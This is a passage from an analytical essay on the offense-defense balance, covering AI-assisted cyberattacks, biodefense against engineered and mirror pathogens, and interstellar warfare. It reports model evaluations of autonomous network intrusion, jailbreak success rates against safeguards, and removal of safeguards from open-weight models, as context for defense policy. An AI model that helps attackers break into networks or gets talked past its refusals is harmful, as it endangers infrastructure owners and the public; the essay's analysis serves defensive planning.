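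Real products have been harder to break. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

These tests all measure attack against a fixed defense. They do not show what would happen if the owner of Zero Energy had first used the same model to search the network for weaknesses, or had set another copy to watch for intruders. Until somebody runs that experiment, the results are strong evidence that attack has become easier, but much weaker evidence about the offense-defense balance.

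### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies have tried to give defenders the head start described in the fourth row of the repair table. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI describes the project as an initiative worth more than $100 million to protect critical software. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that Mythos soon found thousands of serious flaws.

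Defenders' head start lasts until attackers get a comparable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Once a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

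The gap between open-weight models and the leading models may not keep shrinking. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The NCSC still expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

Some attackers may not have to wait, because a state with its own leading AI company can use that company's best models, and others may get past a closed model's safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, so an attacker can keep trying to get a request through. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence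 alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can keep these abilities from hostile actors for long.

A few months of early access is enough time to install a patch that takes 30 days, but not nearly enough to replace a power station's control system. Early access therefore helps most with modern software that its owners can update quickly, and much less with the old systems that are in greatest danger.

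### What a lag exposes

A restrained actor that relies on open-weight models has roughly the same tools as an ordinary criminal, but is months behind a rival state with a leading AI company. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a rival four to seven months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

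The consequences can be worse than this ratio suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol never got all the way through Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run. A defender that had checked such a network with the older model might have found no complete route and wrongly concluded that the network was safe.

The lag also begins again with each new model. A defender may fix every flaw its current tools can find, but a rival with a better model may then find flaws those tools missed. A holder without its own frontier models therefore needs access to someone else's, through an alliance, a contract or a program like Glasswing. Companies choose who takes part in such programs, so a country on poor terms with the companies' governments may have to wait.

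A restrained actor can also make a successful break-in less damaging. After the December test, the NCSC advised organizations to limit what they connect to the internet, watch continuously for intruders, keep tested backups and practice isolating affected systems. These measures help even if the defender doesn't know which flaw an attacker will use. They also require no access to foreign networks, unlike the American policy of defending forward.

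### The price of disconnecting

An actor that cannot repair a system in time can disconnect it. The NCSC recommends this for old systems that their owners cannot scan, repair or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. An isolated machine is much harder to reach, but Stuxnet still infected Iran's enrichment plant, which Iran had kept off the internet.

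Disconnecting a power station from outside networks means sending engineers to check equipment they used to monitor remotely. Repairs also arrive more slowly, which leaves the station more exposed to anyone who does get in. If a year of isolation costs 2% of the damage a successful attack would do, isolation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than two percentage points. Isolation is often worthwhile for a missile battery or a dam, but not for an online shop, which can't trade offline.

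A whole country would lose much more by disconnecting from foreign networks. During the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, some banks blocked traffic from abroad to keep serving customers at home. A country can tolerate that for a few days, but a restrained actor that cut itself off permanently would lose foreign trade and much of its access to the new technology it needs to keep its defenses up to date. It does better to isolate a few essential systems and keep the rest connected.

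### Why network attacks rarely take territory

An intruder can shut down a power grid without controlling the land beneath it. To occupy the land, the attacker still has to send troops past whatever defenses remain. The damage is also often temporary. In December 2015 intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches at substations by hand.

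Network attacks are more dangerous when they open the way for an invasion. Suppose defense has a cost ratio of 10, the attacker spends six times as much as the defender, and superiority is fairly decisive (m is 3 in the earlier contest formula). The invasion then has an 18% chance of success. If a network attack disables half the defending force on the first day, the chance rises to 63%. If it disables nine-tenths, the invasion is almost certain to succeed.

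In February 2022, about an hour before its troops crossed into Ukraine, Russia launched a network attack that disabled thousands of satellite modems there and in other European countries. The Ukrainian army used some of those modems but kept fighting. An attacker cannot be sure beforehand that such an attack will work, and using a flaw may reveal it to the defender, so planning an invasion around a network attack is risky. AI could reduce that uncertainty by finding several independent ways to disable the same defenses.

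The danger is greatest when all of a country's defenses share a weakness. If every drone, radar and missile battery runs the same program, one flaw could disable them all. A nuclear arsenal with only one command link has the same problem. Using several unrelated systems costs more and makes training harder, but it forces an attacker to break each one separately. The country also needs crews who can fire without the network and commanders who can reach them by radio or field telephone. It can test whether they are ready by switching off the network during exercises.

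## Defending against engineered disease

A contagious disease multiplies in every person it infects, whereas a missile can destroy only one target. An attacker who released an engineered disease might therefore do enormous harm for very little money, without having to get past an army. Many writers on security treat biology as the clearest case of attack having the advantage.

### Why attack is cheap

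After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours that a researcher had made a similar virus for about $100,000. Even if an attacker had to spend ten times that amount, the defense would cost a thousand times as much as the attack. The cost ratio, k, would be between 0.0001 and 0.001.

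*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes a RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, who found five differences between attackers and defenders. Four favor the attacker:

- A disease spreads faster than anyone can develop a vaccine.
- Attack is cheaper.
- An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an altered one, while the defender has to prepare for all of them.
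- An attacker can fail repeatedly, but a single failure by the defender could be catastrophic.

Defenders have more money, better equipment and open access to science, though this advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper.

Snyder-Beattie accepts that attack is cheaper than defense, but thinks it matters more whether a country willing to pay for defense could protect most of its people. He imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. The attacker infects the first person, who may be beyond help, but the defender can wall off the other nine. Pathogens cannot get through walls or good filters, and heat, ultraviolet light and common chemicals destroy them.

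The cost of this kind of protection also has a limit, because a rival that spends ten times as much on biological weapons doesn't force the defender to buy ten times as many masks. As with the fully covered border in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a restrained actor that can protect everybody may be safe from this form of attack, even by a much richer rival.

### Why threats of retaliation are weak

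The threat of punishment deters only attackers who expect to be identified and have something to lose. Investigators may not be able to tell whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense recommends investing in better ways to trace outbreaks to their source. But some attackers would not care if they were identified. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons, according to Snyder-Beattie.

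Governments have more to lose, partly because a contagious disease could spread back to their own people. This risk, known as blowback, can deter them without anyone having to decide to retaliate. But it did not stop the Soviet Union from investing heavily in smallpox as a weapon. Snyder-Beattie thinks that Soviet leaders may have planned to use smallpox only after a nuclear war had begun, and that bureaucratic interests had also developed within the program.

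Almost nobody has used biological weapons in war or terrorism. CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports from a workshop that there is no good explanation for this. Deterrence seems weak and the technical barriers seem low, so the taboo may be stronger than people assume. A restrained actor cannot safely rely on a taboo that nobody fully understands, so it has to depend mainly on denial. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* proposes a strategy for the United States based on the same idea.

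### Destroying a society and taking its land

The selection argument works only if expansionists survive their attacks and take over what their victims had. A cult that kills its neighbors and itself leaves nobody to expand, so its attack does not support the argument.

Disease is better suited to taking territory than most means of mass killing, because it leaves farms and factories standing. In 1520 smallpox killed a large part of the population of the Aztec capital, including the emperor, while many of the Spanish invaders were immune from earlier infections. Nobody had engineered the disease, but it helped the Spanish take the land. A modern state that wanted to use disease this way would first have to protect its own population, which would be hard to hide, and the disease might change in ways that made the protection useless.

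A restrained actor still has to prepare for both kinds of attacker, since it loses what it has either way. But an attack meant to capture territory will probably come from a state, which will worry more about blowback and retaliation than a cult would.

### How partial measures add up

Defenses against disease do not have to be perfect. An outbreak grows when the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1, so defenses can shrink it by bringing that number below 1.

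Suppose each case infects three others. If masks cut transmission by 50% and cleaner air cuts what remains by 40%, the reproduction number falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would then produce about 35 new cases, compared with nearly six million without the measures.

| Measures | Each case would infect 3 | Each case would infect 6 | Each case would infect 12 |
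|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| One that cuts transmission by 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| A second that cuts it by 40% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| A third that cuts it by 70% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.08 |

Measures often overlap, which reduces their combined effect. If the masks and the cleaner air mostly protect the same offices, together they might cut transmission by only 60%. Each case would then infect 1.2 others on average, and the outbreak would grow.

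Getting the reproduction number well below 1, rather than just under it, also prevents many infections. An outbreak that has reached 1,000 people infects another 9,000 before it ends if the number is 0.9, but about 370 more if it is 0.27.

### The layers of defense

**Early detection.** A laboratory can sequence all the genetic material in a wastewater sample and look for sequences that are new or becoming more common, instead of testing for one known disease. The RAND report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading 145 billion short fragments a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, along with nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers. This would be most useful against a disease that spreads long before anyone feels ill.

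*The Four Pillars*, a plan for surviving the worst biological attacks, estimates that a first program could cost less than $100 million a year. It aims to detect any new disease a month before most of the world catches it. If infections double every three days, that means detecting the disease when it has reached 0.1% of the world's population, or about eight million people. A country that tests only its own wastewater gets no warning until the disease has arrived, so it also needs data from abroad.

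**Protective equipment.** An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber mask with replaceable filters. A good one stops about 99% of particles. If it also filters exhaled air, transmission between two wearers falls by a factor of about 10,000. The masks work against anything people inhale, last at least ten years in storage, and cost $20 to $80 each.

Between 12 and 45 million workers might be enough to keep essential services running in the United States. *The Four Pillars* suggests that stockpiling masks for 30 million of them could cost less than $500 million, assuming a price of about $17 per mask. At $50 each, the masks would cost $1.5 billion. Snyder-Beattie thinks about $50 million would be enough for Norway. These are small sums for a rich country. It is less certain that people would wear the masks, though a disease that killed most of its victims would presumably persuade more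 people than COVID-19 did.

Filters, ventilation and germicidal light remove or destroy airborne pathogens of any kind. Patel and colleagues recommend treating the air in essential workplaces at a rate equivalent to replacing it 2.5 times an hour. Adding this to a room that already gets one air change an hour would cut the concentration of airborne pathogens to about 29% of its former level. Air treatment gives much less protection to two people talking face to face.

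Far-UVC lamps produce ultraviolet light that kills germs but barely penetrates human skin. In a room-sized test chamber, Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that the lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by about 98%. A whole community is harder to protect than a test chamber because people can catch a disease in places without lamps. *The Four Pillars* proposes spending $5–10 million a year, excluding the cost of equipment, to work out how ordinary people could protect a building within two weeks using household or stockpiled materials.

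**Rapid vaccines.** Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized a vaccine that December. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut that time to 100 days. But a disease that doubles every three days doubles 33 times in 100 days, enough in principle to spread from one case to the entire world. Other measures must therefore slow the disease until even a very fast vaccine is ready. Each vaccine targets a particular disease, although the same factories can often produce a new vaccine quickly.

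**Controls on synthesis.** Companies that make DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer before filling an order. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends such checks. They cost far less than a vaccine stockpile and might prevent an attack entirely. But they work best against known dangers, and a government with its own laboratories can ignore them. A restrained actor also depends on how careful companies in other countries are.

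Governments could also restrict the most dangerous biological data. A researcher interviewed in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) proposes giving legitimate scientists different levels of access, because closing the data to everyone could slow medical research.

### What isolation bought New Zealand

New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreigners on March 19, 2020, when it had only a few dozen known COVID-19 cases, and began a strict lockdown a week later. By June 8 it had no active cases, and people returned to almost normal life behind the closed border. The country went 102 days without finding a case of local transmission before an outbreak began in Auckland that August, and it eliminated that outbreak too.

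The Delta variant, which spread roughly twice as easily as the original virus, arrived in August 2021. Another lockdown slowed the outbreak but failed to end it, and in October the government gave up on elimination. By then most adults had received at least one dose of vaccine. By the end of the year, about 50 people in a country of five million had died. At the American death rate, about 12,000 would have died.

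Isolation therefore gave New Zealand about a year and a half, but foreign tourism nearly stopped, and many citizens abroad waited months for a place in a quarantine hotel. The country still imported goods, including the vaccine, which foreign companies had developed. If nobody had made one, New Zealand would have faced Delta with no immunity and a lockdown that no longer worked. An isolated actor therefore needs its own laboratories or access to someone else's.

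### Whether AI helps attackers

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI chatbots help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt a series of tasks resembling the work of producing a virus.

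Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people succeeded in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group tended to get further through the tasks. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial tested beginners, not trained scientists, and AI companies have released much more capable models since.

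Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives more reason to worry about skilled attackers. The company found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its findings are not comparable to those of a randomized trial.

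Defenders can also use AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects it to spot unusual disease patterns, speed up the design of treatments and help determine whether an outbreak was deliberate. Those uses could shorten the wait for a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

### Speeding up defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed improving the balance by accelerating defensive technology in general, so that it improves faster than the means of attack. He made the proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in favor of accelerating technology. Buterin called his approach d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

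Buterin's argument appeals to restrained actors because defensive technology would let small communities stay safe without submitting to a powerful central authority. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and may have helped it keep its unusually decentralized government. Vaccines, air filters and secure software might likewise help places without mountains stay safe and self-governing.

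In *d/acc* (2025), an update to the essay, Buterin considers the possibility that AI will advance too quickly for defenses to keep up. As a last resort, he suggests a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. That would require the kind of worldwide control that d/acc otherwise tries to avoid.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* objects that a technology that helps in one conflict can do harm in another. In its main example, a country secretly has a contagious biological weapon but fears the disease would spread back across the border. Its neighbor then builds impenetrable walls to stop an invasion by someone else. The walls would also keep the disease inside the neighbor's territory, which makes it safer for the first country to use the weapon.

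The example works only if the walls are nearly perfect, and the author concedes that continued travel between the countries might prevent the problem. Masks and clean air are less likely to cause it because they also protect the target. But if everyone has them, a potential attacker does too, and may worry less about blowback. The author argues more broadly that alliances, investigations and competent governments matter more than inventions. New Zealand's experience partly supports this. Its early success depended on prompt decisions and public cooperation, but it eventually needed a new vaccine.

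### Mirror bacteria

There may be biological threats that none of these defenses could contain. Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each of the most important ones. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be synthetic organisms built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned against ever creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Immune systems recognize invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. Two of the 38 signatories wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and some people who had spent years working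 toward the technology themselves. They expected it to become possible within 10 to 30 years.

A person could catch such an infection from soil, dust or a sick tree as well as from another person. Reducing contact between people would therefore not be enough to stop it, and closing a border would not prevent wind, insects or birds from carrying it across. Respirators would help less, because they could not contain the infection at an environmental source. Snyder-Beattie estimates that the entire American production of antibiotics would protect only about a tenth of the population, who would have to take them every day.

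Patel and colleagues looked at sealed shelters with filtered air, and protective suits for anyone who has to go outside. They consider such defenses plausible but recommend first building prototypes and answering basic questions about how well they would work. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for most of their people, but these could hold only about 0.2% of the world's population, and the food would eventually run out.

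The danger from mirror bacteria is uncertain. They might grow poorly in the wild because they could digest fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but probably no more than 80%.

An expansionist actor would have little reason to use mirror bacteria, since they could kill its own people and ruin the land it wanted. The greater risk is an accident or an attacker who wants to kill everyone. A restrained actor cannot prevent either by defending its own territory. It needs every country with the necessary skills to agree not to create these organisms and to stop well before doing so becomes easy. Most scientists in the field now seem to support such a limit, but they have not agreed on where it should be.

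## Whether star systems and galaxies can be defended

Distance protects a holder in space much as the sea protected the Andaman Islanders. A ship traveling at 90% of the speed of light would take nearly five years to reach Earth from the nearest star, and 2.8 million years from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Nobody has fought a war over such distances, so any estimate of the offense-defense balance has to rely on physics and guesses about what attackers would want.

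Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made a detailed case for the defender in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (November 2025). He imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each home to a technologically mature civilization that uses the energy of its entire galaxy. The civilizations are about equally strong, and nothing travels faster than light. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to spend far more than the defender, and probably more than it could gain by settling the ruins. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who presented the argument in 2026, adds that even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with more of them by staying in its own galaxy than by attacking another.

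Millidge allows for two exceptions. An attacker might hate the defender enough to attack even if it would lose more than it gained, and a young civilization that has not yet prepared its defenses might be easy to defeat with a first strike.

### Lasers

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to reach the defender is the beam itself, but it is hard to aim at a distant target that can change course. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker can predict where a star will be by then, but not where a habitat with engines will be.

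A beam also spreads as it travels. Its radius at the target is about

r = 1.22 λL / D

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the aperture, the mirror or opening that sends out the light. With a wavelength of one micron and an aperture of 1,000 kilometers, a beam from Andromeda would reach the Milky Way with a radius of 29 million kilometers. That is about 0.2 astronomical units (AU), or a fifth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The Earth would catch only about one part in 20 million of the light.

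This would not save the Earth from an attacker with a galaxy's resources. Wiblin estimates that such an attacker could fire 10^35 watts at a single target. If all of it hit the Earth, it would deliver enough energy in about a millisecond to blow the planet apart (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which doesn't match his own figures). If the attack were spread over a radius of 0.2 AU, delivering that much energy to the Earth would take several hours.

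*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, says Millidge ignored this spreading and claimed that an aperture of about 1,000 kilometers could put nearly all its light on a spot a few hundred kilometers across. The critique is right that this is impossible, but it overstates the aperture needed. It gives 10^14 to 10^15 meters, while its formula yields about 10^11 meters, or two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An attacker that had surrounded a star with solar collectors could place transmitters across that width, so the spreading of light does not rule the weapon out, though keeping the transmitters in step to within a fraction of a micron might be impossible.

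The critique also argues that a galaxy-wide array of lasers could not coordinate during a battle, because signals between its parts would take thousands of years. This delay would prevent the attacker from choosing new targets quickly, but the attacker could still plan an attack thousands of years ahead, with each star's lasers firing on a schedule.

Moving targets are a bigger problem for the attacker. Suppose a habitat can change its velocity by one kilometer per second in a direction the attacker can't foresee, and the attacker uses the same 1,000-kilometer aperture:

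| Attacker's distance | Beam radius at the target | Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | How far the habitat may be from its predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 115 kilometers | 20 years | 4 AU |
| 2.5 million light-years | 0.2 AU | 5 million years | 17 light-years |

In both cases the attacker would need about 30 trillion shots to cover every place the habitat could be, or it could widen the beam to cover them all at once. From ten light-years away, a beam that wide carrying the whole output of a star like the Sun would be weaker than sunlight at Earth. With the output of a thousand such stars, it would be more than 200 times as strong as that sunlight, enough to cook an unshielded habitat. From 2.5 million light-years away, even the output of a hundred billion stars would be only about a third as strong as sunlight at Earth. Dodging therefore works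 much better against another galaxy than against a powerful neighbor a few light-years away.

### Relativistic projectiles

An attacker could also throw solid objects at a large fraction of the speed of light. One kilogram moving at 0.9c carries about 1.2 × 10^17 joules, or 28 megatons of TNT, about half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Accelerating it would take at least nine hours of the world's current electricity production. An attacker that controlled a star like the Sun could supply that much energy three billion times a second, so the energy requirement would not prevent a mature civilization from attacking this way.

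The same physics also helps the defender. When a projectile moving at 0.9c hits stationary dust, the impact releases energy equivalent to 28 kilotons of TNT per gram of dust. Wiblin suggests that defenders could scatter dust along the likely approaches to damage incoming projectiles and make them easier to see.

Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and steer toward a moving target. But it arrives later than the light from its launch, which gives the defender a warning time of L/v − L/c, where v is the projectile's speed:

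| Distance at which the defender sees it | Warning at 0.5c | Warning at 0.9c | Warning at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light-hour | 1 hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 10 light-years | 10 years | 13 months | 37 days |
| 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

A defender that misses the launch gets much less warning. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, estimated that a telescope like Hubble might spot a simple interstellar probe approaching at 0.12c only 12 to 24 hours before impact. The impact would release energy equivalent to about 145 gigatons of TNT, more than 20 times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

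The defender only has to push a projectile off course, not destroy it, and a laser can do this by boiling material off one side. The critique objects that this is harder than Millidge suggests, and estimates that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile seen one light-hour away would take 10^20 joules. It assumes the defender has 4,000 seconds, which is the projectile's whole flight time from that distance. But the projectile's light takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender, so only 400 seconds would be left, and the defender would have to push about ten times as hard.

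Even 10^21 joules is only about a hundred-thousandth of the energy the attacker put into the projectile, so for that one exchange the objection supports Millidge's position. This comparison leaves out the lasers and sensors that have to cover every direction all the time, and the projectile's own attempts to steer back.

Breaking up a projectile is less useful. In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that if a defender shatters a billion tons of ice, the same mass is still on its way. If the defender shatters the ice a tenth of a light-year from Earth, while it is moving at 0.5c, and the pieces fly apart at one kilometer per second, only about a millionth of the ice would hit the planet. That is still 1,000 tons, with about 500 times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal.

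### Invasion fleets and self-copying machines

An attacker that wants to take territory has to stop when it gets there. The lasers that launched its ships are far behind, so a rocket must carry its own fuel for braking. The ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterward is

((1 + β) / (1 − β))^(1/(2w))

where β is the ship's speed and w is the speed of its exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light.

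| Speed before braking | Mass ratio with exhaust at 0.1c | Mass ratio with exhaust at 0.5c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5c | 243 | 3 |
| 0.9c | 2.5 million | 19 |
| 0.99c | 310 billion | 199 |

Nuclear fusion could provide an exhaust speed of roughly 0.1c at best. A fusion-powered fleet that approached at 0.9c would need 2.5 million tons at the start of braking for every ton it delivered. It could avoid nearly all of that mass by traveling at 0.1c, but would then take 25 million years to cross from Andromeda.

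Braking also reveals the fleet. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, Millidge explains that the exhaust has to point toward the defender, perhaps for thousands of years. A ship could instead brake without fuel using a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas between stars, but Millidge points out that this drag would also give off radiation the defender could see. When the fleet arrives, its factories are millions of light-years away, while the defender's are all nearby.

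But an attacker may not need a fleet. Sending one ton at 0.9c, with the fuel to stop it, takes about 3 × 10^26 joules, which the Sun produces in less than a second. If that ton is a machine that can copy itself every year from local materials, there will be a billion tons of them after 30 years. Wiblin calls sending such a machine the attacker's ideal. He thinks a galaxy-wide network of sensors could find the machines and destroy them, but it would have to work almost perfectly, even under bombardment.

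A sensor network with gaps would fail badly, because sensors 1,000 light-years from a landing would detect it 1,000 years late. A restrained actor that leaves many of its star systems empty on principle would still have to monitor all of them, or a rival could grow in one unnoticed.

Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, disputes that interstellar war would take too much energy. He describes a 190,000-ton warship that crosses 100 light-years and melts a planet's main cities, using 9 × 10^26 joules for the journey and only 10^22 for the destruction. His figure for the journey leaves out fuel, and even an ideal rocket that turned its fuel entirely into light would have to leave with about 11,000 times its final mass. With that fuel included, the attack takes about as much energy as the Sun emits in eight minutes. Freitas is therefore right that energy alone would not stop an attacker with a star of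 its own from ruining a planet.

### Surprise attacks and retaliation

*Colder Wars* concludes that preemptive strikes are almost certain, which is nearly the opposite of Millidge's conclusion. Gwern argues that nuclear weapons made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War because the attack could come from any direction, devastate its target, get past any defense and arrive with little notice, and that all of this is worse in space. An attacker might also escape blame. Investigators on Earth can trace a nuclear explosion through its fallout, but the victim of a comet from its own outer solar system could not tell from the comet who had pushed it. An attacker could even steal a comet from one star system and throw it at another, so that the victim retaliated against the wrong neighbor.

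An attacker would find it hard to be both anonymous and unexpected. A comet that starts 40 AU from the Sun takes about 46 years to fall to the Earth's orbit, so a civilization that watches its outer system has decades to deflect it. A projectile near the speed of light leaves far less time, but its path points back toward its origin unless it has changed course.

In *Colder Wars*, Gwern concedes that a network of telescopes linked to a giant laser would probably defeat any plausible fleet. A large asteroid might do better, because it could carry lasers embedded in its rock and would only have to survive until impact. Gwern leaves open whether the asteroid or the defender would win, then assumes the worst for the defender.

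A holder can also threaten retaliation. Gwern describes hidden ships that listen for a regular broadcast from home and attack if it stops. Like other automatic systems, this one could start a war by mistake, for example if the transmitter broke. But Korhonen points out that interstellar flights take decades or centuries, so nobody has to decide within minutes. The ships could go and check why the broadcast stopped before attacking.

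Korhonen thinks deterrence would usually work. An attacker trying to eliminate a possible future threat could never be sure it had destroyed every colony and ship, and the survivors would be far more dangerous than before. Other civilizations might also see the attack and conclude that the attacker threatened them. In 1954 an American military study group proposed starting a war with the Soviet Union before it built a large nuclear arsenal. The United States rejected the idea, partly because it could not be sure of escaping retaliation.

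This argument applies mainly to attackers motivated by fear. Korhonen assumes that a civilization able to cross between stars already has all the resources it needs, and doubts that any civilization strips one star system after another, since astronomers have seen no sign of it. The selection argument is about civilizations that do strip system after system. Retaliation might still deter such a civilization if it cares about its own losses, but Korhonen's analysis largely leaves out its motive for attacking, which is to take more resources.

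### Planets, star systems and galaxies

A planet is the hardest of these to defend. It can't dodge, its orbit is predictable far in advance, and a single large projectile could kill everything on its surface. Deflecting 99.9% of incoming projectiles isn't enough if the attacker sends 10,000, because ten would get through. Wiblin takes the Earth's survival as good evidence that no hostile civilization with a galaxy's resources is nearby. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if one had attacked.

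The holder of a star system can spread its people among thousands of habitats, so that no single hit can kill them all, and place sensors and lasers far from anything it needs to protect. It would probably be fairly secure against a neighbor of similar strength. But its neighbors may be only a few light-years away, close enough that a beam would still be narrow when it arrived and that the defender may have as little as a month's warning of a projectile.

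A galaxy has by far the best prospects for defense. It has roughly a hundred billion stars, so it can lose thousands of systems with little loss of strength. An attack from another galaxy also takes millions of years. Millidge compares attacking a scattered, moving civilization of this size to punching holes in a fog.

Scattering reduces efficiency, however. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks defense probably has the advantage in space, raises the possibility that the most efficient large structures are easy to attack because they can't change course fast enough. A swarm of collectors around a star is easy to find and stays where it is. A holder that gives up 20% of its energy to avoid depending on such structures has in effect devoted that energy to defense before anyone attacks, however little energy it takes to deflect a projectile.

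Hiding does not solve the problem either. As the critique points out, scattered habitats give off as much total waste heat as concentrated ones, so an attacker can detect them, although it can't predict where they will be when its weapons arrive. According to the critique, Millidge also suggested sheltering habitats behind a large black hole. But the critique is right that a black hole's gravity bends light around it and can focus a beam on whatever is behind it.

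A group could go further and live on ships that never stop. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) notes that a ship can protect itself by following an unpredictable path. But time passes slowly on a very fast ship. A crew heading toward Earth at almost the speed of light could see 10,000 years of human history go by in less than a year. A harmless species might become a dangerous rival before the crew had time to respond, and the group would struggle to keep up with its rivals' technology.

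All these measures mean leaving planets behind, and Wiblin's version also involves taking hydrogen out of the stars to fuel the habitats. A restrained actor that mainly wants to survive can accept that, but one that wants to keep living on a particular planet, under its own sun, would have to give that up to use the best available defense.

### A much larger attacker

According to the critique, Millidge's result is circular because he assumes the two sides are equal. The objection is fair, and it matters a great deal for restrained actors because one may hold a few star systems next to a rival that has never stopped expanding.

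If stars are spread evenly, resources grow with the cube of the settled radius, so a rival whose territory reaches ten times as far as the holder's has about a thousand times the resources. If the rival can use them all in one place, it can match the holder even when attacking takes 1,000 times as many resources as defending.

But it can't do that quickly. Suppose the holder's territory has a radius of 10 light-years and the rival's has a radius of 100, and the two touch. The rival gathers its forces at the point of contact in ships that travel at half the speed of light:

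| Time spent gathering | Distance the ships can cover | Resources gathered, compared with all the holder's |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 10 light-years | 0.5 times |
| 50 years | 25 light-years | 7 times |
| 100 years | 50 light-years | 51 times |
| 200 years | 100 light-years | 313 times |
| 400 years | 200 light-years | 1,000 times |

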